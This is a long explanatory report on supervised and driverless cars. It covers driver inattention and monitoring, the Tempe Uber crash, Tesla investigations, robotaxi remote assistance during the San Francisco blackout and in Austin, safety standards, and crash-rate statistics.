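All of these difficulties can arise with handwritten software too. A learned controller might make them worse in three ways, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

Nobody can give the driver of a car with a learned system a list of rules from which to predict its failures. The maker of a rule-based system could warn customers that it has no rule for roundabouts, while the maker of a learned one may know only that it handles most roundabouts well. Bainbridge's work supports the concern in principle, because she wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow. However, few customers would have read the code in an older car, and drivers learn about either kind of system mainly by using it. Confirming the concern would require an experiment showing that people predict the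 failures of a rule-based system better, and none of the studies above made that comparison.

The second concern is that drivers will trust a car too much if it drives smoothly, like a careful person. Digital Trends asserts that drivers become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, but it cites no study that separates the effect of smoothness from that of reliability or habit. The Volvo drivers became inattentive with a system that did little more than hold its lane and its distance, so humanlike driving isn't necessary for drivers to lose attention.

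Wang and Zhou provide some indirect evidence. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which drivers kept following the same vehicle after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have approached the vehicle ahead in the period before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car was closing in more sharply than the model predicted a person would. Unhumanlike driving may therefore be a useful warning. A learned controller that approaches traffic like a person, but sometimes misreads what is ahead, might give its driver less warning of this kind. Wang and Zhou didn't test this inference.

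Updates are the third concern. A driver may spend months learning that the car always slows for a certain junction, and then retraining changes what it does there. Waymo's school-bus fault, which followed a new software release, is an example of such a change, but it isn't evidence of how supervisors respond. The three Volvo groups in the IIHS trial used different software versions and behaved somewhat differently, but Ian Reagan, who led the research, said the team couldn't tell whether the software was the reason.

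### The Tempe crash

Paying somebody to watch the road doesn't solve the problem either. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with the company's experimental driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies failures by the operator, the software and the company.

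The operator had set off with her personal phone low in the centre console, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. On the second lap, she looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour). The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

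The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between those labels before changing to "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

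The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about violent stops for false alarms, so they had programmed the car to delay braking for one second if avoiding a crash required very hard or abrupt braking. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when it began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

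Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

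Uber left the operator alone with the task. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Its rules required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It prohibited using phones, and a camera in each car recorded the operator. But managers rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of this operator. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to expect more violations. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

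The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's unsafe crossing, possibly because of drug use, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Automation complacency means watching a system less carefully because it usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

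The fatigue found in vigilance experiments doesn't explain her behaviour well, because the show was streaming before the car reached a public road. She could still respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert signalled that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had taken as long to respond to an alert issued when the software predicted the collision, she would have taken control too late.

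### Gaze, torque and warnings

Carmakers monitor drivers to try to keep them attentive. One method uses a sensor to measure torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Another uses a cabin camera and software that estimates where the driver's face and eyes are pointing and measures how long they have been turned away from the road. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a reminder, then gives more insistent warnings. Some cars eventually slow down or lock the driver out of the driving system for a while.

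Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can apply it without looking up. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot for a month. According to The Star, they covered over 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly prevented stronger warnings. IIHS reports that many of them quickly learned how often the reminders came.

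Drivers have a harder time fooling a camera by nudging the steering wheel, but cameras can fail in other ways. Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main monitor since 2024. According to Tesla's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, camera monitoring doesn't activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 kilometres per hour on a Canadian highway. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with a doll's head. These cases show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often. Even a perfect camera would measure only where the driver is looking, and a person can look at a hazard while thinking about something else.

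The timing of warnings also involves a compromise. If the car warns drivers only after they have looked away for five seconds, it travels 150 metres at 30 metres per second before the first warning. If it warns them after one second, it will also interrupt drivers who are checking a mirror, and they may learn to ignore the warnings.

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. It rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (James, 2024, *IIHS introduces safeguard ratings for partial driving automation systems*). Alexandra Mueller, who led the ratings' development, told Autobody News that many cars don't adequately check whether the driver is watching the road or ready to take control, and that many reminders come too late or are too weak. The ratings are based on design, so they don't measure how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

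### Tesla's recall and the visibility investigation

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. It was Tesla's largest recall over driver supervision. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. According to Digital Trends, a software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

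By April 2024, NHTSA had opened a query into whether this was enough, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. That June, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California, while an officer was managing traffic around an earlier crash. The driver admitted to using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Police didn't confirm whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was active.

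A newer investigation, EA26002, concerns whether Full Self-Driving gives the driver enough warning when its cameras are impaired. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

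A driver in such a car may reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean that the cameras are working. Bainbridge raised the same problem when she asked who would notice that an alarm had failed. The driver can see the glare but can't tell how much it affects the network.

Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened EA26002 in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it. Drivers may also have had little idea what their cars could detect. The investigation is an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. Opening one doesn't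 mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

### The Fairfield crash

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Police had closed four lanes with cones and flares while they investigated an earlier fatal crash. The car hit a patrol vehicle and seriously injured the two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

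Digital Trends reported that investigators hadn't independently confirmed this. According to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on*, the California Highway Patrol didn't say whether the system had been engaged throughout. A driver who was asleep can know that he switched the system on, but not whether it was still on at impact, which the car's logs could show.

If his account is correct, two safeguards failed. The driving software drove into a closure marked with cones, flares and flashing lights, much as Waymo's cars entered construction zones. The monitoring system also let a sleeping man continue at freeway speed. Investigators would need to know how long he had been asleep, whether the camera could see his eyes, and what warnings the car had given. If the system was off, the crash is not evidence about either safeguard.

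### Do supervised cars crash less?

Makers of driver assistance reply that individual crashes don't show whether the technology is harmful overall. They point instead to aggregate figures, such as Elluswamy's claim that Full Self-Driving is twice as safe as manual driving. They have a point, because people also look at their phones in cars without assistance, where nothing else is steering. If the system is good enough, even an inattentive supervisor might crash less often than the same person driving without it.

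The difficulty is making a fair comparison, because people choose when to switch the system on. Suppose cars crash once per million kilometres on freeways and four times per million on city streets, whether a person or the system is driving. If 80 percent of the assisted distance is on freeways, the assisted rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 crashes per million kilometres

If only 20 percent of the manual distance is on freeways, the manual rate is

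0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 crashes per million kilometres

The system then appears more than twice as safe, although it has made no difference. Analysts can correct for road type, but weather, time of day and the driver's caution can distort the result in the same way. Drivers may also switch the system off when a situation begins to look difficult.

How a company counts crashes that follow a takeover also matters. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, the average time to collision was shortest just after the driver had taken over and braked. A company that stopped counting when the system disengaged would attribute many of the resulting crashes to manual driving. It could avoid this by including crashes within a set period afterwards, though some of those would be the driver's fault.

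Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes during part of the period it examined.

A more convincing study would compare similar drivers on the same roads in the same conditions, with and without the system, and count every crash that began while it was engaged. If assisted drivers crashed less, that would support using the system with a supervising driver. It wouldn't show that the car could drive safely without one, since the crash count would leave out any system error that a driver caught in time.

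## Helping driverless cars from a distance

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over when its software can't interpret what is ahead, so its operator employs people elsewhere to help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they organise this work. All seven, including Waymo, Tesla and the driverless lorry developer Aurora (2026), described the procedure in some detail but refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

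### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car turns into a narrow street where a removal lorry blocks the lane, and the software can't tell whether the lorry is about to leave. Going by Waymo's reply, the request would run roughly as follows:

1. The car sends a question along with its view of the scene. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that type of request.
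2. The car stays in control while it waits. If the lorry drives off, the car continues and no longer needs an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an assistant replies.
3. If the lorry stays, the assistant studies the scene and either answers the question or suggests a path. On average, this takes "a matter of seconds" from the time of the request.
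4. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from another car.

One of Waymo's demonstration videos shows the fourth step. An assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride through it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the road when the assistant suggested it.

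Remote assistance differs between companies. A car from Motional, another developer, stops and sends its plan to an assistant, who can approve it or suggest something else, such as two lane changes in a row. Waymo's simplest tasks, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car, have little to do with driving. The hardest go to a senior team in the United States that deals with collisions and the police. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

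### When the person steers

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless connection. In remote assistance, the car does all of this itself, so delays in the connection matter much less.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. If somebody tried to drive a car over the American connection at 15 metres per second, the picture would be 150 milliseconds old when it arrived, and the command to brake would take another 150 to reach the car. The car would travel 4.5 metres in that time, or 7.5 metres if the driver were abroad. The driver's reaction time would add to both distances. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300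 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Another concern in the report is delay in remote assistance. The companies' average one-way network delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. This concern seems weaker, because an assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and a tenth of a second in the network adds little to that. The car also continues to avoid collisions by itself. An answer can still go out of date if, for example, a bus extends its stop arm just after the assistant has looked, but most of that delay comes from the assistant's response time, so a faster connection would barely shorten it.

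If the connection fails during remote driving, the car loses its driver and needs an automatic way to stop. A car with remote assistance still has its driving software. Waymo says its cars can keep driving safely until they find a place to pull over, and Aurora says its lorries would do something similar, such as leaving the freeway. Having the software doesn't help much if the car stopped because the software couldn't determine whether it was safe to move.

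Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its assistants can first send small commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a restart of the system. If nothing else works, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). Tesla told the senator that this gets a badly placed car out of the way without having to wait for someone to fetch it. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a total delay of 300 milliseconds, but Tesla didn't say how long its delays are.

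Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. A specially trained assistant could use it to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Waymo also claims in its reply that some American and Chinese rivals use remote driving. This description comes from a competitor, and practices may differ among the Chinese operators.

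### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo had approximately 70 remote assistants "on duty worldwide at any given time" on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The 70 are therefore the people at work at one moment, and the company must employ considerably more. Its reply gives examples of three nine-hour shifts that together cover the day. If 70 people work each shift and everyone works five days a week, Waymo needs

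70 × 3 × 7/5 = 294 people

before allowing for holidays and illness. This is only a rough estimate, because Waymo adjusts staffing to the time of day and doesn't publish the total.

With 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, each assistant covers about 43 cars. Human Progress (2026) takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio rules out a person driving each car remotely, but it is weaker evidence of how often the cars need help. The 70 assistants can answer at most one request per car every 43 minutes if each request takes a minute, or about every seven minutes if each takes ten seconds.

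The same page reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars and have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, 3,000 cars would need about 1,000 operators on duty. However, the reported ratio is second-hand, and a legal minimum doesn't show how much work the operators had.

The average number of assistants needed at once follows from a short formula:

assistants busy = cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

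The companies keep the real rates secret, so the ones here are invented. If each of 3,000 cars sends a one-minute request every two hours, the result is

3,000 × 1/120 × 1 = 25

The number of assistants busy at once varies by chance. If the cars send their requests independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 25, or 5, so the number would rarely exceed 40, and a staff of 70 would be ample.

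Now suppose something happens that makes every car send a request every ten minutes:

3,000 × 1/10 × 1 = 300

With 70 assistants, a queue forms. Each answer takes one minute, so the assistants release 70 cars a minute. If each car stays where it is until it gets an answer and then drives for ten minutes before it needs another, the queue settles when about 700 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 2,230 are waiting. Each car then waits about 32 minutes for an answer.

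Staffing that works on an ordinary day depends on the cars having unrelated problems, but a power cut gives many of them the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

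The company gave its account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that they can go, and wait until someone handles the request. Lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

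Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

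The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. It also reports that somebody had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent of Waymo's stops.

The city's account concentrates on the people who had to get past the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 separate reports about driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of the incidents affected the fire department directly:

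- Crews answering the original substation fire, to which the first unit came at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo car so that other vehicles could get in.
- A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, on its way to a building fire. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold with the company, 21 minutes after the city had first sent a message telling operators to avoid the area.

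Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 p.m. and kept sending locations for three hours.

City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar but smaller problem had occurred in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

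The two accounts are mostly compatible. The car at the substation was in the way well before Waymo's surge began, but it may have stopped because of the fire scene rather than a dark traffic light. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension prevented new trips, but cars already out still needed answers, and many had to cross more dark junctions to reach a depot. The city admits that it can't use its records to separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut, and says that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

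The network may have caused part of the delay. The power cut also affected mobile service, and LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had slowed some confirmations. Waymo's later filing attributes the long response times to the volume of requests. If connectivity was a major cause, more assistants would have helped less than the load calculation suggests.

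Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. Assistants who take requests one at a time from a pool may not know that the car they are helping is stuck behind another.

Tesla (2026) told the commission that its cars had completed all their rides that day. Those cars use driver assistance, and Electrek points out that each had a human driver, who could look at a dark junction and decide when to go. Tesla's record that day supports having a driver on board, but it doesn't show how Tesla's driverless cars would have performed.

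Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is probably a better remedy than hiring hundreds of people for a rare event, but it removes the human check at some crossings. Waymo says it had introduced that check as a precaution during its early deployment. Whether removing it matters depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo hasn't published.

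### The wrong answer in Austin

The problem in San Francisco was slow answers from remote assistants. Three weeks later in Austin, an assistant gave a wrong answer during one of the incidents that followed Waymo's school-bus recall.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. According to the NTSB, the car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

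The agency doesn't describe what the assistant could see, so any explanation of the error is a guess. But remote assistance makes some mistakes easier to make. A driver who has been on a street for several minutes may have watched the bus slow down and the children gather at the kerb. An assistant joins after the car has stopped, sees the scene through its cameras and has seconds to respond. This assistant may also have seen other vehicles driving past, which could suggest that the bus wasn't loading. Because Waymo's assistants handle short requests, they avoid the long, uneventful watching that wears down supervising drivers, but they start each request knowing very little about the scene.

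The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could refer to either. Waymo also measures its assistants on both speed and accuracy, which could encourage quick answers.

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and the incident does show a limit to what a car can reject. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in it, but it can't easily reject an answer about whether a bus is loading, because it sent the question when its own software was unsure. The lane ahead in Austin was apparently clear, so a check for collisions would have found no reason to stop.

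As a safeguard, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm every "No" about a school bus. After a wrong "No", the car may drive past children who are crossing, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait longer than it needs to. The second check would require more staff and make cars wait longer.

### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, so the companies largely set their own. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. Those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, work seven hours and 45 minutes and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo's assistants practise on recordings of real events, must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. The company says it immediately suspends the certification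 of assistants who make a mistake until they have had more training.

Some outside requirements exist. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that its training conforms to a section of the California DMV's regulations, and Nuro, another developer, said that the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Zoox also operates its unusual vehicle under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. An industry group published a voluntary best practice in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that practice.

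The main dispute is over where the assistants work and which driving licences they hold. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use assistants abroad. It says it trains them on local road rules and gives the most complex emergencies to its American team. Markey's office replies that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American test, because traffic rules differ. That concern is reasonable when an assistant is asked about school buses or unusual signs, but less so when the question is whether a seat is empty. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so requiring the work to be done in the United States would not have prevented that error.

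In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays and reporting. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had called for regulation after the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

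San Francisco has asked California to require operators to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, hold joint exercises with local agencies and provide data on where and for how long cars stop. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase capacity. Its fleet has grown since then, and it reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the invented rates used above, 20,000 cars would keep about 167 assistants busy on an ordinary day and 2,000 in a surge that affected every car.

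## Deciding whether a learned driving system is safe enough to release

Before a developer puts a new version of its software on the road, someone has to decide whether the software's remaining mistakes are rare and mild enough. No single test can show that they are, so developers combine crash records, simulation and, for some small components, mathematical proof. They set out the argument in a document called a safety case.

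### From traced requirements to safety standards

Engineers show that older car software is safe largely by tracing requirements to code and tests. They write a requirement, such as "the car stops for a school bus that displays its stop signals", link it to the code that implements it, and link that code to a test. An auditor can then find requirements that lack code or a test.

With a trained network, engineers can still link the requirement to training examples and tests, but they can't identify a piece of code that implements it. Testers of ordinary software usually measure thoroughness by counting how many branches of the program their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide a fault. This measure doesn't work for a typical network, which performs the same multiplications and additions for every camera frame. Testing it on one picture of an empty car park would run nearly all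 of its code and give almost complete coverage, without showing how the network handles school buses.

Four standards deal with different parts of the problem. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety since 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could avoid it. The most serious ratings require the most rigorous development. Driverless cars need this standard too, since their brakes and computers can fail. But it doesn't cover cases like the footbridge example, where a car braked for a shadow even though its electronics and software worked as designed.

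ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of that kind, where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a supervising driver who falls asleep. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The shadow begins as an unknown hazard and becomes a known one after the investigation. If retraining works, it becomes a known scenario that the car handles safely. Developers also have to argue that few unknown hazards remain, which is difficult because they can't count scenarios they haven't thought of.

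ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies both standards to machine learning. Under it, developers must set safety requirements for the data as well as the network, such as which road users and weather the recordings must include and how accurate the labels must be. They must also plan how they will notice, after release, if the roads no longer resemble the training data.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first published in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, and to justify leaving any of them out. It doesn't prescribe a design or a set of tests.

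None of the four standards sets a crash rate or a number of miles at which a car passes, so each developer has to choose its own acceptance criteria and defend them.

### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

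Suppose a fleet has a true death rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for such a small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To rule out the human rate with 95 percent confidence, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln 0.05 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

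Four days after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, an engineer at NASA quoted this result on a mailing list, along with RAND's estimate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years (Smith, 2018, in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*).

Even a good system could easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. For a fleet ten times as safe, the chance is 74 percent. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

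Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. This doesn't mean Waymo has nearly passed the test, because the human rate covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets, where speeds are lower. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it reports them only within a larger category of serious injuries.

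Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a test based on injuries requires much less driving. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. With that rate in the formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, called the RAND paper dated because people have since explored many limits of such calculations. One limit that matters particularly for learned systems is that the formula assumes r stays the same for all 275 million miles, but developers keep retraining the network.

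### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The latest edition gives these rates, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

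The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers travel 100 miles each and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

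Waymo also raises the benchmark for injuries, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this correction to the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous.

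The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving an old car. Comparing a driving system with that average is a sensible way to estimate how the service changes the current number of crashes, but it sets a lower standard than comparing it with a sober, attentive driver. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

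Waymo's figures for serious injuries are based on very few crashes. The company reports 55 fewer such crashes than expected from the benchmark, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with an exact method for rare events. For 3 observed crashes, a 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between about 85 and 99 percent. This range leaves out any uncertainty in the benchmark, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

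Waymo's own staff do this research, and every author address listed on an early version by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) is at Waymo. That version covered only 7.14 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. Today's rate is higher, at 0.67, but the earlier figure came from about three crashes and a different mix of cities, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the driving has got worse. The method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. A later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people.

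### Independent checks

The best outside check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. Companies have to report many scrapes to NHTSA that a private driver would never report to the police. The researchers therefore read the crash accounts and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers'.

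This judgement affects the result, but not enough to reverse it. If the researchers had wrongly excluded one crash for every two they counted, the total would be 96 and the reduction would still be 52 percent. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), results varied between cities. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo's own page gives a 90 percent reduction for San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes over a longer period, so anyone quoting a percentage should state which crashes it covers.

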